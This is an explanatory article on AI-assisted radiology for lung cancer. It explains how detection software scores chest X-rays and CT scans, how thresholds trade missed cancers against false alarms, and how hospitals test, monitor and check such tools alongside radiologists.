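# AI-assisted radiology for lung cancer: missed cancers, false alarms and the radiologist's check

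## Chest images, lung nodules and what the software reports

In AI-assisted radiology for lung cancer, trained software marks possible cancers on chest X-rays and computed tomography (CT) scans. A radiologist, a doctor who specialises in reading medical images, looks at the same image and writes the report that the patient's other doctors act on. The software misses some cancers and marks many harmless spots, and its marks can sway the radiologist. How much the radiologist's check adds depends first on what each kind of image can show and what the software reports.

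### X-rays and CT scans

A chest X-ray machine sends X-rays through the chest onto a detector. Air-filled lung lets most of them through and looks dark in the image, while bone and the heart absorb more and look pale. *What is Computed Tomography?*, a guide from the US Food and Drug Administration, calls this kind of image a 2-dimensional projection. Each point in it combines everything the rays crossed on their way through the body, so a rib, a blood vessel and a small tumour that lie along one line appear at the same spot.

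CT avoids the overlap by measuring from many angles. The X-ray source circles the patient while detectors on the far side record a snapshot at each position. A computer uses all the snapshots to calculate how much of the X-rays each small piece of the body absorbed. This produces a series of cross-sections, which the computer can stack into a three-dimensional image, according to *Computed Tomography* (2022), a fact sheet from the US National Institute of Biomedical Imaging and Bioengineering (NIBIB).

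CT shows many more nodules than chest X-rays do. Nodules are roughly round spots up to 3 cm across, and they are the usual first sign of lung cancer, though most are benign. In *Diagnostic Performance of Different AI Tools for Chest Radiography*, Ardalı Düzgün, Taşçı and colleagues (2026) compared 1,707 X-rays from an Ankara hospital with CT scans taken within two weeks. CT showed 783 nodules, and the radiologists classed 588 of them (75%) as invisible on the X-ray. That total includes 433 nodules under 6 mm, which the team counted as invisible by definition. Of the other 155, 65 measured a centimetre or less, and most of the rest lay in places that are hard to see on an X-ray or behind bone or the diaphragm.

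### How lung cancer comes to light

Most people with possible symptoms of lung cancer have an X-ray first. England takes over 8 million chest X-rays a year, according to Bramley, Sharman and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*, and very few of them lead to a cancer diagnosis. Woznitza, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway*, followed 93,326 X-rays requested by family doctors and counted 558 people with lung cancer, or 0.6% of the X-rays. Other patients reach hospital only once they are very ill. The National Lung Cancer Audit's *State of the Nation 2026* (2026) covers 39,409 people in England diagnosed with lung cancer in 2024. About 30% of them were diagnosed after an emergency admission, and about 40% were at stage 1 or 2 of 4, before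 the cancer had spread far.

Health services offer screening by low-dose CT, a scan with reduced radiation, to people who have no symptoms but whose age and smoking history put them at high risk. *Upstaging of screen-detected lung cancers during diagnostic assessment* (2026) reports that nearly 70% of the cancers in screening trials were at stage 1, whereas before screening only 28% of UK lung cancers were found at stage 1 or 2. Screening also finds many harmless nodules. *Lung Cancer Screening and Interception* reports that between 25% and 50% of trial participants had nodules on their first scan, but only about 1–3% turned out to have cancer during the trial.

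Nodules are also found by chance, when a CT scan for some other complaint happens to include the lungs. Heart scans reveal nodules in 5–20% of patients, according to *Development of a Pulmonary Nodule Service and Clinical Pathway* (2025). Few of these are cancer either. *Adherence to guidelines for incidental pulmonary nodules* (2025) cites a group of 4,181 patients whose doctors monitored such nodules with CT, of whom 249 (6%) had lung cancer.

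### What the cancer looks like

*Beyond the usual* (Kifjak, Mura and colleagues, 2025) describes the typical lung cancer as a single nodule, or a mass if it measures 3 cm or more, with a smooth, lobed or spiky edge. Most are solid, meaning dense enough on CT to hide the vessels running through them. Of the 31 cancers in *Single-Round LDCT Screening in Men Aged ≥ 70 Years* (2025), 22 came from solid nodules, eight from part-solid ones and one from a purely hazy one. Solid nodules were by far the most common kind, but part-solid nodules were more likely to be cancer (12.3%, against 3.5% of solid ones).

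Other cancers look different on the image and are easier to miss because they lack contrast, a clear outline or an unobstructed view. A ground-glass opacity is a hazy area on CT through which the vessels remain visible, and it can be an early adenocarcinoma, a cancer of gland-forming cells. A cancer behind the heart or the diaphragm may be an ordinary nodule that the denser organ hides on an X-ray. A cancer at the hilum, the root of the lung where the main airways and vessels enter, is surrounded by structures that look similar. A tumour inside an airway may show only as collapsed lung or pneumonia beyond the blockage, as Diederich notes in the *Proceedings of the International Cancer Imaging Society (ICIS) 18th Annual Teaching Course* (2018). A tumour against the pleura, the membrane around the lung, can merge with the outline of the chest wall. Cancer in the wall of a cyst appears as a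 thickening or lump beside a pocket of air. Some adenocarcinomas fill the air spaces in patches and look like pneumonia on the scan.

### From image to score, box and label

Programs that mark nodules have existed for decades. Before deep learning, engineers specified in advance what the computer should look for. *On Segmentation of Nodules from Posterior and Anterior Chest Radiographs* (2018) describes a program that searched the X-ray for circles. However, ribs and vessels can form round shapes where they cross, and many tumours are not round. The review concluded that all computerised systems up to that time missed nodules and produced too many false marks.

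Current software mostly relies on convolutional neural networks, which developers train on examples instead of programming with rules. The network receives an X-ray as a grid of brightness values. Its first layer slides small filters over the grid, each a square of numbers called weights. At every position, the computer multiplies the brightness values by the weights and adds up the products. The sum is high where the local pattern matches the filter. Each later layer repeats the operation on the previous layer's results, so early layers pick out edges and later ones pick out larger shapes. To set the weights, developers run labelled images through the network, measure how far its output is from the labels, and use an algorithm to adjust every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. They repeat this many times.

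The last layer produces a map of the image for each finding. According to *Artificial Intelligence-Based Automated Detection of Chest X-ray Abnormalities* (2026), Lunit INSIGHT CXR, a commercial product developed on 146,717 chest X-rays from a hospital in Seoul, produces ten such maps, including one for nodules. In a common design, the highest value on the nodule map becomes the nodule score for the whole image, and the software marks the area around that peak with a box or coloured patch labelled "nodule". A nodule score of 60% therefore does not mean that the patient has a 60% chance of cancer.

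The operating threshold turns the score into a yes or a no. hChestXR, which Basar, Seker and colleagues (2026) tested in *Default-threshold operating-point validation of a commercial chest radiograph AI system*, has a default threshold of 0.50. The software draws a box only when the score is at or above the threshold, so an X-ray that scores 0.49 for a nodule gives the same blank result as one that scores 0.01. A lower threshold catches more cancers but also flags more harmless spots. Products also differ in how much detail they show the radiologist. The tools listed in *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer* (2025) include one that shows only boxes, one that adds a confidence score from 1 to 10, and several that show a percentage with a heat map.

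CT software searches a whole 3D scan and usually reports more than chest X-ray software does. The program in *Artificial intelligence as an independent reader of risk-dominant lung nodules* (2025) first picks out candidate spots, then runs a second set of networks to discard false ones. It outlines each remaining nodule and classes it as solid, part-solid, nonsolid or calcified. The radiologist receives each nodule's lobe, slice number, type, diameter and volume.

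### Detecting, estimating and sorting

All of the products above detect findings, marking where each one is and naming it. Other software estimates how likely a nodule or a whole scan is to mean cancer. Martins, Hanna and Axtell (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Evolving Paradigm of Lung Cancer Management*, cite a system by Ardila and colleagues that predicts lung cancer from low-dose CT with an "area under the curve" of 94%. Given one scan from a person with cancer and one from a person without, it would score the first higher about 94 times in 100. In early 2026 the FDA cleared a screening product for both detecting and diagnosing suspicious lesions.

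Worklist software runs in the background and moves examinations with certain findings up the radiologist's queue, without drawing anything on the image. Bramley and colleagues worked with Annalise Enterprise CXR, which comes in two versions, one that shows overlays to the reader and one that only assigns a priority. European and British rules treat these as separate intended uses, and good results in one do not carry over to the other. For instance, a badly drawn box could mislead a reader but would not affect the queue.

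### Measuring the errors

To count errors, researchers need a reference standard, which is whatever the study treats as the truth, such as a biopsy, a CT scan, later follow-up or the verdict of an expert panel. They then sort every case into one of four cells. The table shows the results for the worklist software that Bramley and colleagues ran silently in Greater Manchester on 13,802 X-rays from family doctors' patients.

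| | Cancer | No cancer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 132 (true positives) | 2,855 (false positives) | 2,987 |
| Not flagged | 6 (false negatives) | 10,809 (true negatives) | 10,815 |
| Total | 138 | 13,664 | 13,802 |

Sensitivity is the share of cancers that the software flags, here 132 of 138, or 96%. Specificity is the share of cancer-free cases that it leaves unflagged, here 10,809 of 13,664, or 79%. The positive predictive value is the share of flagged X-rays that belong to someone with cancer, here 132 of 2,987, or about 4%. The negative predictive value is the share of unflagged X-rays that belong to someone without cancer, here 99.9%.

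These counts come partly from a model. The team did not follow up the 13,802 patients. It assumed that 1% had a visible cancer and took the 96% sensitivity from 1,282 earlier patients with confirmed cancer. The original reports had already described an abnormality in all of those earlier cases, so the figure doesn't measure sensitivity to cancers that people overlook. Some team members work for the companies that supply the software and its platform.

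The team could shift the balance between sensitivity and specificity by choosing which findings counted as a flag, much like moving a threshold. The table reflects a choice of 32 findings. With 18, sensitivity fell to 91% and specificity rose to 90%; with 41, sensitivity was 97% and specificity was 63%. Martins and colleagues take this trade-off as a reason to keep AI in a supporting role under human oversight. That conclusion seems too quick, since radiologists face the same trade-off. A human check helps if the human makes different mistakes from the software, and the trade-off alone doesn't show whether that is the case.

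Predictive values also depend on prevalence, the share of people examined who have the condition:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

In the study by Basar and colleagues, 9.7% of the 940 patients had a nodule or mass visible on the X-ray. Sensitivity was 77% and specificity 89%, which gave a positive predictive value of 43%. With the same sensitivity and specificity but a prevalence of 1%, the positive predictive value would be about 7%. The negative predictive value rises as prevalence falls, so it can make a poor tool look good. At the 1% prevalence assumed in Manchester, software that never flagged anything would still have a negative predictive value of 99%.

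### What the radiologist checks

In radiologist validation, a radiologist checks the software's output against the image and the patient's history before anyone acts on it. (Researchers also use "validation" to mean testing a tool on a collection of images.) The radiologist looks at each marked place and decides whether something is there and what it might be. The unmarked parts of the image need the same attention, because a false negative leaves no mark to check. Depending on the arrangement, the radiologist sees the marks before or after a first look at the image.

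Radiologists rely heavily on information outside the image. A spot that has not changed in five years is far less worrying than a new one, and a shadow in a patient with a fever may well be an infection. Software often lacks this information. In *Can AI substitute the first reader in chest radiograph screening?* (2026), three programs analysed each X-ray without access to earlier examinations, while the human readers could view previous images when there were any.

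A finding that the radiologist confirms is still not a diagnosis. *Anatomical-Contextual YOLOv8–YOLOv12 Framework for Pulmonary Nodule Detection in CT* (2026) cites a group of more than 627,000 older Americans with a newly found nodule, among whom the incidence of cancer was 3.2% in the first year. Kifjak and colleagues note that a definite diagnosis of the form of lung cancer that resembles pneumonia usually requires a tissue sample.

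## Testing a tool before installation and after updates

A hospital choosing chest X-ray software usually starts from the maker's figures, which describe other hospitals' patients. Sheffield Teaching Hospitals in England has twice tested how commercial software would perform on its own patients by running it on past X-rays. *Evaluating the performance of artificial intelligence software for lung nodule detection* (Maiter, Hocking and colleagues, 2023) describes the first test, which ran a Samsung nodule detector on 5,722 consecutive X-rays requested by family doctors. The hospital's multidisciplinary team, the specialists who settle each cancer diagnosis together, diagnosed cancer in 92 of the patients.

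The software caught 61% of the cancers, slightly fewer than the 66% the radiologists caught in their original reports, but it raised far more false alarms. If every flag had led to a CT scan, the hospital would have scanned 999 people by following the software and 171 by following the reports.

### Seven tools on the same X-rays

Ahmed Maiter, who led that test, published a larger one with colleagues in the journal *Radiology* in May 2026. AuntMinnie's *AI devices vary widely in lung cancer detection* reports that they ran tools from seven makers on the same 5,235 X-rays, one per patient. Hall (2026), in *Comparative Radiology Study Reveals 'Significant Variability' with AI CXR Software*, reports that 72 patients had a confirmed cancer visible on the X-ray. The table gives the lowest and highest results on each measure, and results in different rows may come from different tools.

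| | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 20.8% (15 of 72) | 77.8% (56 of 72) |
| Specificity | 58.9% | 98.4% |
| Positive predictive value | 1.5% | 28.4% |
| Area under the curve | 0.80 | 0.94 |
| Extra false positives compared with radiologists' reports | 10 | 2,039 |

Three of the seven tools detected more of the cancers than the radiologists had reported, and four detected fewer. All seven raised more false alarms than the radiologists had.

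This spread doesn't fit a simple difference in thresholds, with some makers accepting more false alarms to catch more cancers. A predictive value of 1.5% means about 65 false alarms for each cancer found. At the lowest specificity in the group, a tool would have raised about 2,120 false alarms, so the tool with the 1.5% predictive value can have found at most 33 of the 72 cancers, while another tool found 56. A department therefore can't assume that a tool that raises many false alarms also finds many cancers.

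A tool with a good area under the curve can still miss many cancers if its threshold is too high, because the area only reflects how well the tool's scores rank patients. *Comparison of commercial AI software performance* (2024) came from Project AIR, an earlier independent programme whose results looked more encouraging. HospiMedica's *AI Outperforms Human Readers in Detecting Lung Nodules on X-Rays* gives areas of 0.86 to 0.93 for four tools, against an average of 0.81 for human readers. Three of those four makers were also among Sheffield's seven, where the areas were broadly similar.

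The tools also disagreed about which X-rays to flag. Their Fleiss' kappa was 0.24, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means they always agree. Different thresholds explain part of this disagreement, because a tool that flags about 40% of X-rays can't often agree with one that flags 2 or 3%.

The study has limits. All the X-rays came from one hospital and one radiography system. With 72 cancers, each sensitivity has a margin of error of roughly 10 percentage points. The gap between 21% and 78% is much larger than that, but the order of the tools in the middle is uncertain. The makers also used different labels, so the team had to decide which ones counted as a tumour. In one published example, a tool outlined the abnormal area but labelled it collapsed lung. The team tested the software without a radiologist using it.

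In an accompanying editorial, Cornelia Schaefer-Prokop and Steven Schalekamp of Radboud University Medical Centre in the Netherlands replied that it is just as important to find out why the tools differ. They want researchers and professional societies to develop a common framework for such comparisons. A hospital can reject a tool that finds only 15 of 72 cancers without knowing why it misses the rest. The reason matters more for tools with middling results, because a badly placed threshold may be fixable, but a hospital can't fix a network that doesn't recognise certain tumours.

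### What a threshold does to 10,000 X-rays

Suppose a department runs a tool on 10,000 X-rays from family doctors' patients, and 0.6% of them come from people with lung cancer, the rate in the LungIMPACT trial by Woznitza and colleagues. That makes 60 X-rays from people with lung cancer and 9,940 from people without it. At a sensitivity of 80%, the software flags 48 of the 60 and misses 12. At a specificity of 90%, it also flags 994 X-rays from people without lung cancer. The positive predictive value is 48 ÷ (48 + 994), or 4.6%.

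The next table adds a higher and a lower threshold for the same imaginary tool.

| Threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity | Cancers found | Cancers missed | False alarms | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher | 60% | 97% | 36 | 24 | 298 | 10.8% |
| Middle | 80% | 90% | 48 | 12 | 994 | 4.6% |
| Lower | 90% | 75% | 54 | 6 | 2,485 | 2.1% |

Moving from the higher to the middle threshold finds 12 more cancers but adds 696 false alarms, or 58 per extra cancer. Moving to the lower threshold finds another six, with about 250 more false alarms for each. Whether the extra cancers justify the false alarms depends on what happens after the software flags an image. Hall reports that Maiter's team would favour specificity where a flag sends the patient straight to CT, and sensitivity where the software sorts the reading queue or helps a radiologist who is looking at the image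 anyway.

Glasgow researchers Duncan, Dudman and colleagues (2026) showed in *Flagging urgent suspicion of lung cancer with AI CXR algorithms* how much a department can gain by setting the threshold itself. They used qXR, one of the products in the Sheffield comparison, which scores each X-ray separately for 22 findings. They first flagged an X-ray whenever any of five findings chosen by radiologists, such as a nodule or a mass, passed the maker's recommended threshold. On 979 test X-rays, this caught 33 of the 77 that a panel of radiologists considered urgently suspicious for cancer, with 76 false alarms.

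The team then used 1,902 other X-rays to combine four scores into one weighted score. They set a single threshold to flag 15% of X-rays, a share based on local radiologists' capacity. On the same test X-rays, the new rule caught 46 of the 77, again with 76 false alarms. A lower threshold caught 64, with 169 false alarms. One of the four scores was for tuberculosis, which the patients didn't have. It was useful because the software's labels overlap, and a single lesion can score highly on several of them.

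The Glasgow threshold did not transfer well even within the city. When the team applied it to 983 hospital X-rays, mostly from inpatients, it flagged 26% instead of 15%. A department may need different thresholds for different groups, and *Threshold optimization in AI chest radiography analysis* calculated them separately for inpatients and outpatients. Not every product allows this. hChestXR hides the scores below its default threshold, so *CT-Referenced Diagnostic Performance and Complementary Error Patterns of Artificial Intelligence* could not assess the effect of a different threshold.

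### Test sets with too many cancers

Developers often test on enriched sets, which contain far more cancers than a clinic would see, because so few ordinary X-rays show cancer. The earlier tests of the Samsung detector used 800 X-rays, 75% of which showed cancerous nodules. Its sensitivity in those tests ranged from 51% to 79%, with 0.10 to 0.30 false marks per image. Sheffield's results, a sensitivity of 61% and 0.18 false marks per image, fall within those ranges.

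Maiter and colleagues nevertheless describe considerable underperformance, chiefly because the positive predictive value was only 5.6%. The software worked about as well as before, and the predictive value was low mainly because most of the patients didn't have cancer. With Sheffield's sensitivity and specificity, a set with 75% cancers would give a predictive value of about 92%.

Enriched sets can also hide a tool's weaknesses if they leave out the cases it is likely to get wrong. The images used to develop and test the Samsung software included no masses and no diseases other than cancer. Of the 22 visible cancers that the software missed in Sheffield, nearly two-thirds were masses more than 3 cm across, which are the tumours a radiologist would find easiest to see.

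### What counts as the truth

Sensitivity also depends on which cancers a study includes. A chest radiologist in Sheffield who reviewed the 92 X-rays knowing the diagnosis could see the cancer on 75. Counting only those raises the software's sensitivity from 61% to 68% and that of the original reports from 66% to 80%. The seven-tool comparison also counted only visible cancers. This is a fair way to compare tools, but it overstates the protection for patients, because some cancers aren't visible on the X-ray.

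The Ankara study by Ardalı Düzgün and colleagues, which paired X-rays with CT scans, shows how large this effect can be. The team compared two commercial tools, labelled A and B, at their makers' default thresholds. Of the 195 nodules that the radiologists judged visible on the X-ray, tool A marked 139 and tool B marked 98. The table shows how those results change when more of the nodules seen on CT are included.

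| Nodules that count | Number | Sensitivity of tool A | Sensitivity of tool B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible on the X-ray | 195 | 71% | 50% |
| All of 6 mm or more on CT | 350 | 40% or more | 28% or more |
| All on CT | 783 | 18% or more | 13% or more |

The last two rows are minimums, calculated as if the tools had marked none of the nodules that the radiologists had judged invisible. The team left those nodules out of its count. The gap between the tools is more trustworthy than either tool's sensitivity, since the same nodules counted for both. Tool A had the higher sensitivity but also made more false marks, 146 to tool B's 92.

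The Ankara radiologists had the CT findings in front of them when they judged whether a nodule was visible, and people who know where a nodule is tend to see it. They probably counted some faint spots that nobody would notice in an ordinary reading, so 71% and 50% probably understate the software's performance slightly.

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Performance of a deep-learning algorithm for referable thoracic abnormalities on chest radiographs*, measured how the definition of a true abnormality affects the sensitivity of a version of Lunit INSIGHT CXR. They used 5,887 X-rays from people attending health checks in South Korea, all of whom had a CT scan within a month. With the help of CT, radiologists identified 618 people with an abnormality needing follow-up, and the software's sensitivity for these cases was 70%. Three other radiologists then looked at the X-rays of those 618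 people. At least one of them saw an abnormality in 405 cases, and the same software's sensitivity for this group was 83%. The team also counted a mark as correct if it overlapped the true abnormality by a single pixel, whereas Sheffield's first test treated a mark in the wrong place as a miss.

Many studies have no CT or biopsy for most patients and use radiologists' opinions instead. If the software finds a cancer that the radiologists overlooked, the study counts it as a false alarm. The Glasgow figures have this weakness. The panel considered 7.9% of the X-rays urgently suspicious, many times the share of such patients who turn out to have lung cancer. It also judged the X-rays without the patients' histories or earlier images. The panel agreed with 38% of the new rule's flags, but that doesn't mean that 38% of the flagged patients had cancer.

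Large studies often can't use a panel, so they rely on a language program to extract the correct findings from existing reports. Storey, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *AI Triage of Normal Chest Radiographs*, did this for 63,083 X-rays at five English hospital sites. Experts then reviewed the cases where the triage software and the reports disagreed. They threw out 412 because the language program had misread the report, and found 31 clinically significant misses by the triage software. Without that review, the language program's errors would have far outnumbered the misses the team was looking for.

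### Slices, scanners and patients' positions

Slice thickness matters when testing a tool on CT. Each slice averages whatever lies within its depth, so a 4 mm nodule in a 5 mm slice blends with the air around it and looks fainter than in a 1 mm slice. Hospitals still read many scans in thick slices. *Diagnostic performance of commercial AI systems versus participating radiologists* tested two commercial tools on the 5 mm slices of 102 patients. The tools found 80% and 89% of the nodules and masses, with 5.3 and 8.0 false marks per scan. Two radiologists found 90% and 94%, with 1.6 and 3.6 false marks per scan. The study didn't run the tools on thin slices of the same patients, so slice thickness may or may not explain the tools' results, but they are still relevant to a department that reads 5 mm slices.

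X-rays also vary. Hospital staff X-ray very ill patients in bed with a portable machine, which gives a poorer image. In Ankara, tool B's sensitivity for fluid around the lung was 72% on standard X-rays and 45% on portable ones, while tool A's sensitivity hardly changed. Basar and colleagues found that hChestXR's results differed between the centres in their study, but could not tell whether the patients, the machines or local habits were responsible. A hospital whose equipment or patients differ from those in a published test cannot reliably adjust the figures by calculation alone.

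### Running the software on local images

A department can test the software on its own images before anyone relies on it. Awais and Rehman (2026), in *From plug-and-play to institution-calibrated radiology AI*, describe a minimum test that a hospital without data scientists could carry out. Staff define what the tool is for and collect a representative set of local images. They compare the tool's output with radiologists' readings or a better reference standard, and check the results separately for each main scanner, imaging protocol and care setting.

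The set is most useful if the department keeps the same images and settled diagnoses for every later test. If a new version of the software then gives different results, the version is the cause, because nothing else has changed. *Implementing artificial intelligence in chest diagnostics for lung disease* (Ramsay, Herbert and colleagues, 2026), a study of the introduction of chest software in the English health service, lists sending suppliers example data to train the tool as a possible preparation. The supplier should not have the test images, however, because a tool tends to do better on images its maker has used for tuning than on new patients.

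Lung cancers are rare, so it makes sense to build the test set in two parts. To measure sensitivity, the department can use the cancer team's records to find the X-ray that each patient had before the diagnosis. This part must include X-rays that the radiologist reported as clear, which were missing from the Manchester worklist study. To measure specificity, the department can use consecutive X-rays from a few ordinary weeks. It can then calculate the positive predictive value from the two results and the local prevalence.

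The department can then run the software silently on new patients, hiding the results from the people treating them, as Storey and colleagues did for 12 months. A silent run tests the whole process, including whether images reach the software. In Glasgow, the server could not fetch 59 of the X-rays.

In England, much of this testing has come after the purchase. In 2023 NHS England put £21 million into chest software for 66 hospital trusts. Regional networks chose the suppliers by scoring their tenders. Ramsay and colleagues found that some networks decided on documents alone, while others also heard presentations. The trusts ran the tools on selected local scans, and in some cases in "shadow mode", once the contracts were signed, so a trust that found its tool flagged too many X-rays would already have bought it. NHS England had expected the tools to be in use by December 2023, but by November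 2024 only 24 of the 66 trusts were using them.

### How many cancers a test needs

A small test can easily give a flattering or damning result by luck. The usual approximation for the number of cancers needed is

number of cancers = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) ÷ d²

where p is the expected sensitivity and d is the margin of error. The 1.96 gives a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true value 95 times in 100. For a sensitivity near 80% and a margin of 10 percentage points, the formula gives 3.84 × 0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 0.01, or about 62 cancers. If 0.6% of X-rays belong to someone with cancer, the department would need some 10,300 consecutive X-rays to collect them. A margin of 5 points would take 246 cancers, or 41,000 X-rays.

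With only 20 cancers, the margin of error for sensitivity is about 18 points, and a department could hardly tell a good tool from a mediocre one. This is another reason to collect the cancers from past records, and small hospitals may have to pool theirs. Specificity is much easier to measure, since a thousand cancer-free X-rays are enough to estimate a specificity of 90% to within 2 points.

Comparing two versions on the same images takes fewer cases than these margins suggest, because the comparison depends only on the cancers that one version catches and the other misses. Ardalı Düzgün and colleagues compared their two tools this way, using McNemar's test. Suppose a frozen set has 62 cancers, and a new version misses six that the old one caught and catches none that the old one missed. If the versions were equally good, a split at least that uneven in either direction would happen by chance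 about 3% of the time, so the department would have good reason to ask the maker what had changed.

### After an update

A hospital in Cleveland ran into this problem with a tool that uses low-dose CT lung screening scans to measure calcium in the heart's arteries, not to detect cancer. Carey describes in *Opportunistic screening leads to AI performance discovery* how the vendor replaced version 1.3 with version 1.4 and advertised better performance. Radiologists noticed that the results had shifted and ran both versions on 110 patients' scans. The new version found eight of ten stents, while the old one had found none. But in patients without stents, the average calcium score fell from 453 to 289, and 18 patients dropped from the moderate category to the minimal one.

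The comparison shows that the results changed, but it doesn't show that the old scores were right. The radiologists preferred the old version in most cases, but that was a subjective judgement. The vendor had made the update under a predetermined change control plan, under which the FDA approves in advance certain future changes and how the maker will test them. Such a plan doesn't require anyone to test the new version on a particular hospital's patients.

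A frozen test set can't show how a new scanner affects the tool, because its images all came from the old one. *The impact of updated imaging software* studied this in breast ultrasound and found that some models still worked with new imaging software while others generalised poorly. When a scanner or its software changes, a department therefore needs to test the tool on images taken after the change.

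Between tests, the simplest measure to monitor is the share of images that the software flags, because it requires no diagnoses. *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology* describes a proposal to borrow statistical process control from factories, where staff set limits for normal variation and investigate anything outside them. The hypothetical tool above, at its middle threshold, would flag about 104 of every 1,000 X-rays. Chance alone would rarely take the count below 75 or above 133, so 160 flags in a month of 1,000 X-rays would warrant investigation. But the count is almost useless for detecting missed cancers, because 1,000 X-rays include only about six cancers. If sensitivity fell from 80% to 60%, the software would flag about one fewer X-ray.

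A log of disagreements between the software and the radiologists' reports picks up more. In *Artificial intelligence-assisted double reading of chest radiographs*, the two disagreed on 5,289 of 25,104 X-rays. A radiologist reviewed them all in under five hours, at about three seconds each, and found 47 whose reports had missed relevant findings. Disagreement was more common on CT in *AI in Lung Nodules on Chest CT*, where the software's results differed from the report in 546 of 650 scans. The radiologist who reviewed those differences sided with the report in all but two. A sudden change in either pattern could be an early sign of a problem.

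The log leaves out every cancer that both the software and the radiologist missed. For software that works without a radiologist, *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* suggests having radiologists read a random sample of the images it marks as normal. This is sensible but slow, because in the example above only about one in 750 unflagged X-rays belongs to someone with cancer, so a sample of 500 would often contain none. Checking the earlier X-rays of each patient newly diagnosed with cancer takes far less reading for each missed cancer found, but the results come months late.

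Few hospitals seem to monitor their software this closely. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* describes current practice as mostly manual and reactive, with a lot of informal feedback and occasional audits. Cook, Klug and colleagues, who monitor 17 algorithms at the Mayo Clinic in the United States, found few published accounts of practical experience with monitoring (*State of the AI*, 2026).

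Monitoring also requires someone who can act on the results. Awais and Rehman want each hospital to name who is responsible for a tool locally and who can pause it. They say any hospital should test a tool, but it can adjust the threshold only if the product and local rules allow it, and retraining will almost always involve the maker and the regulator. In Cleveland, the radiologists stopped relying on the new version but could not simply switch back to the old one and had to negotiate with the vendor.

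## Checking an image the software calls clear

Radiologists may search an image less carefully after the software calls it clear. The benefit of a full search depends on how many of the software's missed cancers a person can see. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Replace Humans for Detecting Lung Tumors on Radiographs?*, Hamanaka and Oda (2024) studied 174 patients who had a malignant lung tumour surgically removed in Kawasaki, Japan. Their hospital runs a commercial program, EIRL X-ray Lung Nodule, on every frontal chest X-ray. Before surgery, the program marked the tumour on at least one X-ray in 90 patients and missed it in the other 84.

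Doctors could see 14 of those 84 missed tumours on the X-ray. Eight of the 14 overlapped normal structures such as the collarbone, and the program had simply overlooked the other six. Most of the remaining 70 were hidden behind normal anatomy, very small or too hazy to show. A doctor's check would have caught about one in six of the missed tumours, and perhaps fewer in practice, because these doctors knew each patient had a tumour.

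The share was much higher in Sheffield's first test, where a radiologist could see the cancer in about two-thirds of the cases that the Samsung software missed. Most of the visible cancers were large masses, which that software had never learned to recognise. The value of checking a clear image therefore depends on the software's weaknesses. In the LungIMPACT trial, patients whose cancer was missed by both the software and the radiologist waited a median of 177 days for a diagnosis, according to UCLH Biomedical Research Centre's *AI-driven prioritisation of abnormal chest X-rays*.

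### No mark, a wrong label and a mark too wide to use

Examples from Sheffield's comparison of seven tools, reproduced by AuntMinnie, show three ways software can fail on a visible cancer. In one, three of the tools found nothing on an 86-year-old woman's X-ray, although it showed a Golden S sign, a pattern that strongly suggests cancer.

The sign usually appears in the right upper lobe. A thin boundary called a fissure separates this lobe from the one below, and on a normal X-ray it often shows as a fine, roughly level line. If a tumour at the root of the lung blocks the airway to the upper lobe, the blood absorbs the trapped air and the lobe shrinks. The outer part of the fissure then moves upwards, but the tumour holds the inner part down, so it bulges around the lump. On the image, the line looks like a stretched, reversed S. A radiologist can tell from this curve that the lobe has collapsed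 and that a mass probably caused it.

No one knows why the three tools found nothing. One likely reason is that a collapsed lobe with a tumour at its inner end forms a large pale area without the round outline of a nodule.

A fourth tool did mark the abnormal area on the same X-ray, but it labelled the area "segmental collapse" and gave no other hint of cancer. The label was correct but left out the cause of the collapse. On another X-ray, a tool labelled two nodules in the right lower lobe as infection. A doctor who followed that label might prescribe antibiotics and not order a CT scan. The marks on both X-rays were in the right place, so a study that only compared locations would count them as successes. In both cases the radiologist has to look at the marked area as if it had no label and decide what could have caused the abnormality.

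The last example is an X-ray of a 77-year-old woman with a tumour at the right hilum. The tool's mark included the tumour but covered most of her lungs, so the radiologist would have had to search the image as if it were unmarked. Such a mark could still move the X-ray up a reading queue, so this failure matters more in software that points out findings than in software that sorts a worklist.

These images don't show how common each failure is. Hall notes that the team did not analyse the results quantitatively lesion by lesion.

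The software can also mark something harmless on an X-ray and miss the cancer. Maiter and colleagues show two examples from Sheffield's first test. In one, the Samsung software marked a first rib but missed a cancer in the left lower lobe. In the other, it marked a pacemaker but missed a cancerous nodule at the left hilum. After dismissing a false mark, the radiologist needs to search the rest of the image just as they would search one with no marks.

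### Cancers behind the heart, diaphragm and bones

Tumours behind the heart or below the dome of the diaphragm have little contrast on a frontal X-ray, and some software is also designed to exclude these areas. The Kawasaki program, for example, looks for solid, nearly circular spots between 0.5 and 3 cm across that don't overlap other organs.

The program's results varied a lot with the tumour's position. It found none of the 18 adenocarcinomas in situ, very early cancers that have not yet invaded the surrounding tissue, so the table leaves them out.

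| Position on the X-ray | Tumours | Marked on at least one X-ray |
|---|---|---|
| Apex (top of the lung) | 15 | 9 (60%) |
| Upper field | 55 | 35 (64%) |
| Middle field | 28 | 22 (79%) |
| Lower field | 48 | 21 (44%) |
| Hilum | 10 | 3 (30%) |

These percentages are generous, because most patients had several X-rays and a single mark on any of them counted as a success. Hamanaka and Oda blame the poor result in the lower field on overlap with the heart, liver and diaphragm. They also cite a study in which a different program found 87% of cancers in unobstructed lung but only 50–64% of those in blind spots such as the apex, the hilum and the area behind the heart.

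Human readers have trouble in the same places as the software. Researchers at Ramathibodi Hospital in Bangkok reviewed 75 lung cancers that human readers had missed on X-rays and found that normal anatomy overlapped the tumour in 88% of them, according to MedImaging International's *AI Can Help Radiologists Avoid Missed Lung Cancer on Chest X-Ray Images* (2023). A second look at the same frontal image may therefore add little, but the radiologist can adjust the contrast to show more detail behind the heart. The radiologist can also check whether the whole edge of the diaphragm is sharp, since a tumour touching it can blur it.

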